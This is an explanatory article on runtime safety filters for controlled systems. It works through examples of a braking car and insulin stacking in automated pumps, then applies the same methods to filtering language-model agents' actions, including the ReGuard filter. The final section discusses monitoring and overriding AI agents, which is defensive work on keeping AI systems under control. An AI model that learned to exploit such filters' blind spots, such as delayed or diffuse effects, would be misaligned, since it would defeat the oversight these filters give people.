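# Runtime safety filters and the delayed or indirect effects of AI agents' actions

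## What a safety filter is and when it overrides

A safety filter is a program that runs alongside a machine's controller, checks each action the controller proposes, and substitutes another when the proposed one would make a later failure unavoidable. Engineers developed the method for aircraft, vehicles and robots. Auto GCAS, a ground-collision avoidance system on fighter jets, monitors a human pilot's flying and takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Other filters are used on drones, walking robots and self-driving cars, whose controllers are often neural networks that nobody can fully verify.

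These machines are convenient to filter because their motion follows known physics and their actions take effect within seconds. Researchers have begun to train similar filters for agents built on language models, but many of these agents' actions lack both properties. For example, a line of code may first run months after an agent wrote it, and a large sale on a market changes what other traders do next. Whether a filter can override such actions in time depends on what it computes and when it acts on the result.

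### Monitor, fallback and switching rule

Many research communities have built safety filters under different names. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviewed the main families and found the same three parts in all of them. The monitor takes the current state and the proposed action and returns a number, where zero or more means the action is safe. The fallback policy is what the filter does when it overrides the controller, such as braking or halting. The third part is a rule for switching between the controller and the fallback. The simplest rule lets the proposed action through if the monitor returns zero or more and otherwise replaces it with the fallback action. Most existing filters use a yes-or-no rule of this kind, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), though some blend the two actions or search for the safe action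 closest to the proposed one.

The monitor tests whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from then on if the controller took the proposed action, rather than whether the action is harmful in itself. If the fallback works from the starting state, and the filter only allows actions after which it still works, then it will work at every later step. Hsu and colleagues prove this as a general theorem and point out that the fallback may never run, because the filter only has to preserve the option of using it.

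### The safe set and the safety value function

To define "safe from then on" precisely, the designer specifies a failure set, which contains the states that count as failure, such as a car touching an obstacle or a drone on the ground. The safe set contains the states from which some policy can still avoid the failure set forever. This excludes some states where failure hasn't happened yet. For example, a drone flying towards a wall too fast to turn away is already outside the safe set, even though it hasn't hit anything.

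How much smaller the safe set is depends on the system's dynamics. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed the safe set for a small simulated car on a race track and plotted it at several speeds. The set shrinks inward from the track's edges as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

Finding some safe set is easy, but designers want the largest one, because the machine may not use any state left out of it. A robot that never moves will not bump into anything in a building where nothing else moves, but it is probably no use to its owner. Early self-driving prototypes had a milder form of this problem. When they could not find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic, they would settle for the off-ramp.

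The safety value function describes that largest set with a single number per state. Let l(s) be the margin in state s, usually the distance to the failure set, with negative values for states inside it. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give the standard definition, which in plain notation is

V(s) = max over policies of the minimum over time of l(s_t)

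When the system starts in state s and follows a given policy, its margin reaches some smallest value. V(s) is the largest of these smallest values across all possible policies, so it measures how close the system comes to failure even under the safest policy. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable.

This value function takes the minimum over time, whereas the value functions of ordinary reinforcement learning add up rewards. The worst moment therefore sets the value, and a good stretch afterwards can't make up for it as it could in a sum.

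Nobody can try every policy over an infinite future, so in practice engineers use an equivalent equation that relates each state to its successors:

V(s) = min{l(s), max_a V(f(s,a))}

Here f(s,a) is the state that follows when the system takes action a in state s. The equation, which is related to the Bellman equation in dynamic programming, sets the value of a state to the smaller of the current margin and the value of the best state the system can reach next. Because the value of that next state already accounts for everything after it, the calculation only has to look one step ahead.

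The filter allows a proposed action a if V(f(s,a)) is zero or more. Otherwise, it picks the action that leads to the highest value. Hsu and colleagues call this filter "perfect" or "least-restrictive" because it overrides only actions that would take the system directly out of the largest safe set, after which failure would be unavoidable. The controller can therefore pursue its task without regard for safety.

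### A car that has to stop

A car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stalled lorry. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² and, to keep the arithmetic simple, cannot steer. Stopping takes four seconds and a distance of v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 m. The margin l is the distance d to the lorry, in metres. The best possible action is to brake fully at once, which stops the car d − 40 metres short of the lorry, so at this speed V = d − 40.

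So V is 10 m when the car is 50 m from the lorry. The Bellman form gives the same result. With time steps of 0.1 s, one step of braking leaves the car 48.025 m from the lorry at 19.5 m/s. It needs 38.025 m to stop from that speed, so the value of that next state is 10 m. One step of coasting leaves the car 48 m away at full speed, where the value is 8 m. V is the smaller of the present margin, 50 m, and the better of the two next values, 10 m, so it is 10 m.

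If the controller keeps commanding a constant speed, the filter allows it at 50 m, because the next state has a value of 8, and continues to allow it until the car is 40 m away. Another step at the same speed would put the car at 38 m with a value of −2, so the filter brakes, and the car stops right at the lorry's bumper. If the filter had braked one step later, the car would have hit the lorry at about 4.5 m/s.

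A one-step check tests only whether the next action, or the state right after it, is a violation. If it runs ten times a second on the same car with the same sensors, it passes every action until the lorry is less than 2 m away, because only then would the next state be a collision. Full braking over those 2 m slows the car only from 20 m/s to 19.5 m/s before it hits the lorry.

A longer lookahead helps only if it is long enough. For example, a check might test whether the car can avoid a collision during the next two seconds. Under full braking the car covers 30 m in that time, so it passes the check until the lorry is about 30 m away, and by then a crash is certain.

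If the brakes respond one second late, the car travels 20 m before they engage. It then needs 60 m to stop, and V becomes d − 60 for a car that has not started to brake. A filter that still assumes a stopping distance of 40 m gives the brake command 40 m from the lorry. The car is 20 m away when the brakes engage, and it hits the lorry at about 14 m/s.

| Filter | Brakes respond | Command comes at | Result |
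| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step check | at once | under 2 m | hits at 19.5 m/s or more |
| Two-second check | at once | about 30 m | hits at about 10 m/s |
| Value function | at once | 40 m | stops in time |
| Value function that ignores the delay | one second late | 40 m | hits at about 14 m/s |
| Value function that includes the delay | one second late | 60 m | stops in time |

All five filters pass or replace one action every tenth of a second. They differ in how much of the future their tests take into account and in whether the tests are right about it. A filter that handles one action at a time can still account for slow harms, provided that its value function extends far enough into the future.

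The point of no return is the moment after which no available action can prevent the failure. Where a value function exists, it is the moment V turns negative. The recovery window is the time between the action that causes the failure and the point of no return. In the car example, suppose that action is setting the cruise control 100 m from the lorry. With good brakes, the point of no return is 40 m from the lorry, which the car reaches after three seconds, so the recovery window is three seconds. The detection lag is the time between the point of no return and the first visible sign of failure. If nobody notices anything before the impact, the detection lag is two seconds.

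With the late brakes, the recovery window is two seconds and the detection lag is three. The crash comes five seconds after the driver's action in both cases. So the delay takes one second from the period in which a filter could help and adds it to the period in which nothing looks wrong but the crash can no longer be prevented.

Neither period is specific to collisions. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter trained for a robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. Once the arm has pulled the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the sweets will spill even if it slows down or tilts the bag back, although none has left the bag yet. A camera that detects sweets on the table would register the failure only after the detection lag.

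### How a short plan can protect for ever

A filter can give lasting protection without V. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a predictive safety filter, which looks a fixed number of steps ahead but still guarantees safety beyond them. At every step, it searches for a plan of N actions whose first action is as close as possible to the one the controller proposed. Every state the model predicts along the way must satisfy the constraints, and the last state must lie in a terminal set, a region where a simple, known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

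If the filter finds such a plan, it applies the first action and searches again at the next step. If it finds none, it solves the same problem with a shorter horizon. This shorter problem always has a solution because the rest of the last successful plan still leads to the terminal set. When that plan runs out, the system is in the terminal set, and the known controller takes over and can keep it there.

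For the car, the terminal set is every state in which it is stopped short of the lorry. At 20 m/s, the plan has to cover at least four seconds for the car to stop. A filter that can plan only two seconds ahead finds a plan that ends at rest only from speeds of 10 m/s or less, so it never lets a car that starts slowly exceed 10 m/s. The short horizon limits the car's speed but keeps it safe. The two-second check in the table has the same horizon but doesn't require the plan to end in the terminal set, and it lets the car crash.

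Hsu and colleagues give a related example of a robot that explores a building without a map. Its filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within the space its sensors have already found to be free. The filter needs no information about the rooms beyond, because the robot can always stop within that space.

Predictive filters are one of three main ways to build a safety filter. Another, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes V by working backwards from the failure set over a grid of states. It recovers the largest safe set up to numerical error, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six. Neural networks can approximate V for far larger systems, but a learned value function has no guarantee of its own. The Skittles filter of Nakamura and colleagues works from camera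 images, and in their experiments it cut safety failures by 63.6% compared with running the imitation-learned controller unfiltered.

The third way is to use a control barrier function, which is zero or positive on some safe set. The filter limits how fast the function may fall, and the limit tightens as the function approaches zero. The car's V can serve as this function. If V may fall by at most half its current value per second, coasting at 20 m/s becomes too fast once V drops below 40, so the filter starts to brake gently at 80 m instead of fully at 40 m. Wang and colleagues note that there is no universal method for finding such a function, and that the safe sets it describes are often smaller than the largest safe set.

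In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) call a filter "last-resort" if it waits until V reaches zero and then takes over completely. They compared this kind of filter with a smooth barrier-function filter in a racing simulator with 83 people. The smooth filter was at least as robust, and drivers reported more comfort and a stronger sense of control with it. Overriding at the last useful moment also leaves no margin for error, so many filters built on learned values act a little early. Tabbara and colleagues, for instance, require a value somewhat above zero to allow for learning errors.

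Learning brings in a further limit that matters a good deal for slow effects. Standard reinforcement learning methods are not guaranteed to find the solution of the Bellman equation above, so designers train on a discounted version instead:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{l(s), max_a V(f(s,a))}

The discount factor γ lies just below 1. Wang and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues, and they show that the solution approaches the true value function as γ approaches 1. In a closely related continuous-time method, they describe choosing the discount rate as choosing an effective safety horizon. With extreme discounting, the solution depends only on the present margin.

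Discounting can make a filter pass a state from which failure is certain. Suppose the margin is +1 in every ordinary state and −1 in every failed one, and failure is certain in exactly n steps. The true value is −1, but the discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value turns positive at n = 69, so a filter that tests only its sign would pass the state if failure were 69 steps away. At ten steps a second, that is about seven seconds, which is long enough for the example of the car and the lorry. To detect a harm that arrives after 1,000 steps, the filter would need γ above 0.9993.

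### Three conditions

All these guarantees hold only under certain conditions. For the car, the conditions are met so readily that they are easy to overlook. They are harder to meet when an action has a delayed effect, one that appears long after the action and possibly after the agent has stopped.

The state must include past actions whose effects are still to come. Hsu and colleagues define the state as a collection of variables that suffices to predict the system's behaviour. Position and speed do not suffice for a car whose brakes respond one second late. Suppose two such cars are each 50 m from a lorry and travelling at 20 m/s. The first driver pressed the brake 0.8 seconds ago, so that car will travel another 4 m before the brakes engage, then 40 m while braking, and stop 6 m short of the lorry. The second driver has not braked yet and will crash even if they brake now, because that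 car needs 60 m to stop. A filter that uses only position and speed must treat the two cars alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding the last second of commands to the state fixes this, which adds ten numbers at ten steps a second. An insulin pump's filter would likewise have to account for hours of earlier doses.

Sometimes whether a failure has occurred depends on the past, as when a rule requires one thing to happen before another. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) handles such rules by defining the failure set over histories of states instead of single states, and constructs a least-restrictive filter on that basis. In principle, then, a filter can take a long history into account, as long as someone knows what information that history needs to include.

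The model must then predict what those things will lead to. If the car's brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² where the model assumes 5, the filter still brakes at 40 m and the car hits the lorry at about 6 m/s. A model learned from data can also make wrong predictions about situations the data did not cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model trained on images of a toy car that never showed the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model had to predict what would happen there, it predicted that the car would jump out of the region to a safe spot. A filter that relies on such predictions will allow actions it should stop. The paper's solution is to count highly uncertain predictions as failures, so that the filter steers away from situations the model has not learned.

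Another remedy is to plan for the worst case within a bounded range, say brakes anywhere between 4 and 5 m/s². The filter would then brake at 50 m, which is early enough for any value in that range. But the range has to stay narrow. A model that allows anything to happen next is never wrong, but it leaves no action that the filter could pass. This problem is tolerable for brakes and wind, because engineers can measure the range, but it is much harder for the reactions of other people.

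The model also has difficulty with diffuse effects, which are spread over many small actions, many people or many systems, none of which looks harmful alone. The margin has to measure the total effect. If it measures only each action's effect, the filter allows every action, however accurate the prediction.

Finally, the fallback must still work when the filter switches to it. The theorem of Hsu and colleagues holds for any fallback, good or bad, as long as the monitor is accurate about what that fallback can achieve. However, *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which applies the three parts to an AI system's interactions with people, notes that a filter with an ineffective fallback has to intervene often and confines the interaction to a small set of situations.

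Engineers of physical systems have a fairly concrete list of what can go wrong at this point. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and AI, calls for enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays, up-to-date estimates of the state, corrective actions the machine can carry out, and another fallback if the optimisation fails. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that an emergency manoeuvre must end in a condition the vehicle can hold safely, and that the handover between backup systems can itself fail, a risk that research on algorithms tends to neglect.

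For many machines, and for most software agents, the fallback is to stop. This assumes a safe stop, meaning that halting the agent leaves the world in a safe state. The assumption holds for the robot in the unmapped building because nothing else there moves. It fails for a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway, and for an agent that halts after sending an order, because halting doesn't withdraw the order.

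## An insulin pump, where each dose acts for hours

An insulin pump can stop at any moment, but stopping doesn't remove the insulin it has already delivered. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. In an automated system, a sensor measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it under the skin.

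The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre). Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Glycemic Safety Tube* that too little insulin damages blood vessels, kidneys and nerves in the long run, while too much can cause a coma or death. According to *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, the effect of rapid-acting insulin peaks after roughly 90 minutes and may last up to eight hours, and this delay is the main difficulty for the algorithms. However, physiologists have good models of what insulin does during those hours, so its delayed effects are largely predictable.

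### A second dose after an hour

The following example is arithmetic, not dosing advice. Suppose a person's glucose is 250 mg/dL and the target is 120. One unit of insulin lowers glucose by a total of 50 mg/dL, spread evenly over four hours. The person doesn't eat, and nothing else affects their glucose. The first dose is (250 − 120)/50 = 2.6 units.

After an hour, a quarter of that dose has acted, and glucose is 217.5 mg/dL. An algorithm that uses only this reading calculates that glucose is 97.5 above the target of 120 and gives another 1.95 units. But the 1.95 units of the first dose that have yet to act would have brought glucose down to 120. With the extra dose, it falls to 22.5, which is life-threatening. This error is usually called insulin stacking. An algorithm that counts the insulin still to act subtracts those 1.95 units from the 1.95 it would otherwise give, so it gives no extra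 insulin.

| Hours after first dose | Glucose with no second dose | Glucose with 1.95 units more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 217.5 | 217.5 |
| 2 | 185 | 160.6 |
| 3 | 152.5 | 103.8 |
| 4 | 120 | 46.9 |
| 5 | 120 | 22.5 |

Two hours after the second dose, the readings still look like a successful treatment. They fall below 70 only after about 2 hours and 36 minutes. But the person could have taken at most one more unit without ending below 70, and the pump passes that limit while delivering the second dose. After that, switching it off can't prevent the failure. If switching off the pump is the only fallback, the recovery window is practically zero and the detection lag is more than two and a half hours.

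Another fallback would move the point of no return. The wearer can eat sugar, and some systems also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. But the wearer has to be awake to eat sugar, which is one reason low glucose at night is such a concern.

The safety value function has a simple form in this example. Let G be the current glucose and let the margin be G − 70. Glucose can only fall here, so the smallest margin is the one left when all the insulin has acted:

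V = G − 50 × IOB − 70

IOB stands for insulin on board, the insulin that the pump has delivered but has not yet acted. Just before the second dose, V is 217.5 − 97.5 − 70 = 50. A dose of 1.95 units lowers it to −47.5. A filter based on V would allow up to one unit. The dose calculation gives zero units because its target is 120, while the filter only has to keep glucose above 70.

As with the car whose brakes respond late, the current reading alone doesn't determine V. It also depends on pending insulin, meaning insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act. At a reading of 217.5, a dose of 1.95 units is safe for someone with no pending insulin but dangerous for someone with 1.95 units pending. The ordinary filter works again once the state includes the pending insulin.

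The state needs only the total insulin that has yet to act, rather than a list of past commands like the ten the car needed, because each remaining unit lowers glucose by the same amount no matter when the pump delivered it. With meals, timing matters too. If food raises glucose sooner or later than the insulin lowers it, glucose can leave the safe range even when the total rise and fall are equal.

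### How pumps count active insulin

Commercial pumps already do this bookkeeping. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* describes an Omnipod pump that uses the same straight-line count as the example. If the wearer sets the duration of insulin action to four hours, the pump counts 5 units of a 10-unit dose as active after two hours and subtracts them from any correction it suggests. *AIDCare*, a proposed system for managing diabetes, has a typical formula for the whole calculation:

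dose = carbohydrate / grams covered by one unit + (glucose − target) / fall per unit − IOB

The calculator replaces a negative result with zero. Immediately after the mistaken second dose in the example, the formula would give 1.95 − 3.9 = −1.95 units. To correct the mistake, the pump would have to remove 1.95 units of insulin from the body, which it can't do.

Newer systems combine the count with a forecast. The Omnipod 5 predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead and adjusts delivery every five minutes, according to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement by two diabetes associations. Its count of insulin on board includes earlier corrections, meal doses and all the insulin the algorithm has delivered automatically. A one-hour forecast alone would not have caught the second dose in the example, because glucose would still be 161 an hour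 later.

The pump's count of insulin still to act is accurate only if the pump is set to the right duration of insulin action. The Omnipod 5 accepts settings from two to six hours. Suppose the setting in the example is two hours but the insulin acts for four. Two hours after the first dose, glucose is 185 and 1.3 units have yet to act, but the pump counts none. It gives another 1.3 units, and glucose ends at 55. A correct setting may also become wrong later, because a person's response to insulin keeps changing. For this reason, *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* (Villa-Tamayo, García-Jaramillo et al., 2022) argues that the limits on a controller's doses must adapt to the wearer's current situation.

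Manufacturers handle insulin action time differently. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* notes that users of Tandem's Control-IQ can't change it. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* reports that the CamAPS FX algorithm estimates it for each user and adjusts it.

### Filters for insulin delivery

The simplest filter for a pump shuts it off when glucose is too low. In the example, a shut-off at 70 mg/dL would change nothing, because 0.95 units of insulin already delivered would have yet to act. A shut-off helps more in practice because it interrupts the steady background dose that real pumps also supply. A better filter stops the pump when it predicts that glucose will fall too low. *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* reports more than 7,000 nights of home use for one such system.

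Other filters limit insulin on board directly. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints for a Hybrid Artificial Pancreas* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) extends a safety layer that sits outside the main controller and caps insulin on board. The algorithm adjusts the cap in real time, with separate rules for fasting and for the hours after a meal, because a fixed cap would be either too loose during fasting or too tight after a meal. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* describes a similar layer. When estimated insulin on board nears its limit, the layer raises the controller's glucose target, which in effect suspends delivery.

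A learned filter can test each dose against a forecast for the individual patient. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built such a filter in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They used eight reinforcement learning algorithms to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated patients under safety constraints. Policies that met the constraints on the training patients often violated them on new patients, whose bodies responded differently to insulin.

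The filter takes the policy's most likely doses, pairs each with every available meal size and predicts the resulting glucose curve. The predictor is a neural network that combines several learned response patterns, weighted to fit the patient's recent data. If a curve leaves the safe range, the filter lowers the probability of choosing that combination. It uses 80 mg/dL as its lower limit instead of 70 to allow for prediction errors. When glucose is below 60, it stops predicting, blocks all insulin and recommends carbohydrate, for example 15 grams.

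Kwon and colleagues tested the filter in 72 combinations of algorithm, diabetes type and age group. For the strongest algorithms, it increased the time patients spent in the target range by 13–14%. However, it lacks the guarantee that a predictive filter with a terminal set gives, because its penalties are finite and the policy can still choose a dose that the filter has marked as dangerous. The filter also switches off its predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, a range where small sensor errors had led it to recommend sugar repeatedly.

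Singh and colleagues do prove a guarantee, by building the limits into the controller. They use a standard model with three state variables: glucose, the insulin in the blood and a "remote" insulin action that lags behind it. The last two represent the effects still to come from insulin already delivered. The controller uses the glucose level to set a target for the insulin action, uses that target to set one for the insulin in the blood, and uses the second target to set the pump rate. The proof shows that when the system reaches the edge of any permitted band, it moves back inside.

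At the upper limit, this requires a strong enough pump. At the lower limit, the pump can help only by stopping, so meeting the requirement depends on how quickly the body clears insulin. With the paper's average parameters and a resting glucose of 80 mg/dL, the body raises glucose by 0.28 mg/dL per minute when it is at 70 mg/dL. Any insulin still acting at that point must lower glucose more slowly than that. In the worked example, which leaves out this natural recovery, the two doses together lower glucose by 0.95 mg/dL per minute, more than three times the recovery rate. The controller has to act hours earlier to prevent this.

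In 300 simulated three-day runs with varied patients and meals, glucose stayed between 70 and 180 the whole time. The researchers then tested the controller on six virtual patients in a more detailed simulator, which has 13 state variables and isn't covered by the proof. With three meals a day, glucose was in range 93.4% of the time and above 180 the rest of the time, which is less dangerous than falling below 70.

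The same paper tested a conventional controller with a barrier-function safety layer. In a virtual patient three times as sensitive to insulin as the controllers' model assumed, this controller kept glucose in range 98.5% of the time and never let it fall too low. With a sliding mode controller, the same patient's glucose spent 34.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL. The harm from a wrong model can thus depend on how cautiously the controller uses it.

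### How delay shrinks the safe set

Computer scientists have studied the general problem by treating control as a game against the environment. In *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*, Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020) consider a robot in a small room that must avoid a child, whatever the child does. The two take turns, and the robot's information arrives late, its moves take effect late, or both.

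Only the sum of the sensing delay and the action delay matters. A robot that sees the room two turns late and whose moves take effect two turns late faces the same problem as one that sees it immediately but whose moves take effect four turns late, because both respond to a situation after four turns. A slow glucose sensor therefore adds to a pump's delay in the same way as slow insulin.

The paper adds the pending moves to the state as a queue. Each new move joins the back, and the move at the front takes effect. This turns the delayed game into an ordinary one that standard methods can solve, but makes it much larger. A room of 4 × 5 squares has 360 states without delay. The robot has nine possible moves, so two pending moves multiply the number of states by 81. With a few extra states for the start of the game, the total is 29,242 at a delay of three turns.

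A longer delay never makes a game easier, because a controller that gets information sooner can always wait before using it. To save computation, Chen and colleagues' algorithm therefore solves the game without delay first, discards the states from which the robot can't stay safe, and then repeats the calculation for each longer delay. For the 4 × 5 room and a delay of three turns, it took 0.63 seconds instead of 51 minutes.

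The safe set shrinks at each step and may disappear. In a 4 × 4 room, the robot can avoid the child indefinitely if the delay is two turns or less, but at three turns no strategy guarantees this, so more computation would not help.

A queue would be impractical for a pump if it had to list every possible dose history. With one decision every five minutes over four hours, even a choice between one fixed dose and none gives 2⁴⁸ histories, about 280 trillion. Pumps avoid this because the effects of insulin doses roughly add up, so they can track a total or a few model variables instead of the whole history. When pending actions interact, such a summary may not exist.

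*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) turned this method into a safety filter, called a shield. The filter starts from the last observed state, works out every state the system could be in after the pending actions, and passes an action only if it is safe in all of them. In one experiment, a robot collected treasures while a child chased it. As the delay grew, the filter kept the robot farther from the child, and the robot collected less.

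| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Overrides in 2,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

These are averages over 100 runs. Three steps of delay reduced the robot's score by 37%. The researchers also tested the method in a driving simulator, where the filter prevented collisions with another car at an intersection in every scenario they tried. With longer delays, however, it braked earlier and often unnecessarily, because it allowed for the worst the other car could do.

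### Predicting past the delay

Barrier functions avoid the list of states by using a prediction. Suppose a command takes effect after a fixed delay τ. The filter cannot change what happens before then, because the commands for that period have already been sent. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) therefore calculates the state at time t + τ from the current state and the stored commands, and applies the usual barrier condition to that predicted state. The predicted state responds to the new command without delay, so the standard theorem holds again.

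In the worked example, the glucose reading after an hour is 217.5, but the predicted value once all pending insulin has acted is 120. The next dose should depend on the predicted value.

The theorem has to assume that the system stays safe during the first delay period, because a filter can't undo a bad command given before it took over. This period is about a second for a car, but several hours for someone who switches on a pump shortly after a large injection.

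Prediction also gets harder the further ahead it goes, especially when other people are involved. Molnar and colleagues simulated a car that follows another with a one-second delay. A filter that ignored the delay failed even when the car in front kept a constant speed. A filter that used prediction worked until the car in front braked, which the prediction had not allowed for. The filter stayed safe once it assumed the car in front might brake at up to 2.5 m/s².

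That assumption allows for an error of 2.5 m/s in the other car's speed and 1.25 m in its position after one second. The speed error grows in proportion to the delay, and the position error grows with the square of the delay. At ten seconds, the same formulas give 25 m/s and 125 m, and a filter that allowed for both errors would rarely let the car follow another vehicle.

Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, add limits on the commands themselves. Even when some commands meet the safety limit and some meet the command limit, there may be none that meets both. The paper derives a condition for when such a command exists. The same kind of conflict arises with a pump, since its dose can't be negative.

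Some delays are part of the system itself, such as the incubation period of a disease, rather than a lag between a command and its effect. In *Control Barrier Functionals*, Kiss, Molnar and colleagues (2022) handle these delays by treating the system's whole course over the delay period as its state. The safe set then has infinitely many dimensions, but the filter still has only a simple linear constraint on the next command. The method also covers effects spread over time, which is a better description of how insulin acts than a single fixed delay.

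### What the filter has to know

All of these methods need a known delay, or at least a limit on it. Chen and colleagues show that a maximum delay is enough when information arrives irregularly, because the controller can hold early messages until that delay has passed. An insulin pump cannot hold back insulin that the body absorbs faster than expected, so its designer has to allow for the whole range of absorption rates, which differ between people and change over time in the same person.

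The filter must also measure or estimate the state. A pump's sensor measures only glucose. Singh and colleagues estimate the other two variables from the glucose readings, the record of doses and a model with average parameters, and their proof requires the error in these estimates to stay within a limit. This is workable because the algorithm can soon check each estimate against new glucose readings. If glucose falls faster than the model predicts, the algorithm can correct its estimate within the hour.

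Finally, the filter can account only for effects whose causes are recorded. The pump records every dose it delivers, but if the wearer also injects insulin with a pen and doesn't enter it, the filter will underestimate the insulin still acting and may pass a dangerous dose even if its model is perfect. The record of meals can also be wrong, because the pump doesn't control them and many systems still depend on the wearer to announce them. If someone announces a meal, receives the insulin and then doesn't eat, the pump has calculated the dose correctly for the announced meal but can only stop delivering more insulin.

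## Language-model drivers, shoppers and advisers behind a learned filter

The filter for an insulin pump works because physiologists have measured what insulin does over several hours. Nobody has comparable measurements of the effects of most language-model actions. A model's answer to a question may have no effect or lead to a fire, depending on what the reader does with it.

In *Human-AI Safety*, Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University and Jaime Fisac of Princeton University describe a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl. A check on the wording would pass this sentence, but the child may pick a metal bowl and put it in the microwave a few minutes later. The chatbot should have specified a microwave-safe bowl at the start. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that nobody can judge an output's safety in isolation, because its consequences depend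 on how people respond to it over time.

They treat the exchange as a game between the AI system and the person, which adds a second player to the safety value function:

V(z) = max over AI policies of the minimum over human policies and over time of l(z_t)

Here z is the AI system's internal record of the exchange, and l is the margin. V(z) is the smallest margin reached if the AI system does its best to keep the person safe and the person responds in the worst way the designer considers possible. The designer has to choose which responses count as possible. In the kitchen, these surely include picking a metal bowl. It is less clear whether they should include running the microwave for an hour, and each response included rules out some answers the chatbot could otherwise give.

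The guarantee for vehicles carries over as long as the person stays within the range. However, it covers only what the system counts as a failure, and the system may not recognise every failure. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot may never detect that a remark has hurt someone. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that systems could learn what counts as failure from explicit rules, the common sense in language models, a user's statements (about an allergy, for example) and the user's behaviour.

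*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGuard, short for "recovery guardrail", a filter for language-model agents built on this basis and tested in three simulations. Bajcsy and Fisac advised the work.

### Failure as an outcome

Most guardrails for language models classify text and refuse prompts or answers that resemble known harmful examples. ReGuard instead defines failure as a set of states of the world. For a shopping assistant that must leave the user enough money to live on, Pandya and colleagues suggest using the bank balance minus the monthly cost of living as the margin. The command to buy a $300 coat is the same text whether the account holds $5,000 or $500, but the margin after the purchase is $4,500 smaller in the second case. The margin also covers diffuse effects, since twenty purchases of $15 lower the balance as much as one coat.

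The filter has no direct access to the world. Its state encodes recent observations and actions, going back at most as far as the language model's context window. This can meet the first condition from the car example, that the state must include past actions whose effects are still to come, but only if the text mentions those actions and they still fit in the window. The simulations didn't test this, because the filter needed only the car's current position or the shopping cart's current contents.

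### Training on consequences

ReGuard is a small language model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it in simulators by reinforcement learning, using the discounted equation from the first section in a form that gives a value to each action:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) l(s′) + γ min{l(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}

Here s′ is the state of the world after action a, and z′ is the filter's new record of it. During training, the simulator carries out the action and returns the margin l(s′), so the filter learns from the action's outcome and no one has to judge the text. Once trained, the filter can score a proposed action without predicting the next state.

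A language model scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and normally chooses among the highest-scoring ones. The training turned these scores into safety values. Most of the 128,256 tokens in Llama's vocabulary would make nonsense at any given point, so the search covers only the most likely ones, which together make up 90% of the original model's probability. Fine-tuning usually keeps a model's language sensible by penalising departures from the original scores, but that would have shifted the safety values, and the filter needs zero to mark the boundary between safe and unsafe.

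A piece of advice may be dozens of tokens long, but the world changes only once the sentence is complete. The researchers therefore set the discount factor γ to 1 within a sentence and to 0.99 between steps in the world, so that a long warning isn't discounted more than a short one.

ReGuard uses the simple yes-or-no switching rule, and its fallback is the action it assigns the highest value. It needs only the text and the proposed action, so it can guard agents whose weights and training data are secret.

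### Steering around obstacles

In the driving simulation, a car moves at a constant 10 m/s along a track with two round obstacles. Every half second, a language model receives a description of the car's position, its heading and the distances around it, and chooses left, right or straight on. Hitting an obstacle or leaving the road counts as failure. The car also has a goal at the far end, so the researchers used a version of the equation for checking whether the car can still get there safely.

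They first let each policy steer the whole way. They also trained a reference policy that received the car's exact position as numbers instead of a written description.

| Policy | What it learned from | Reached the goal | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | outcomes, with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Short-sighted, informed judge | whether each answer matched the reference | 81.9% | 16.2% |
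| ReGuard | outcomes, with text descriptions | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Short-sighted, realistic judge | a language model's verdict on each answer | 44.4% | 55.6% |
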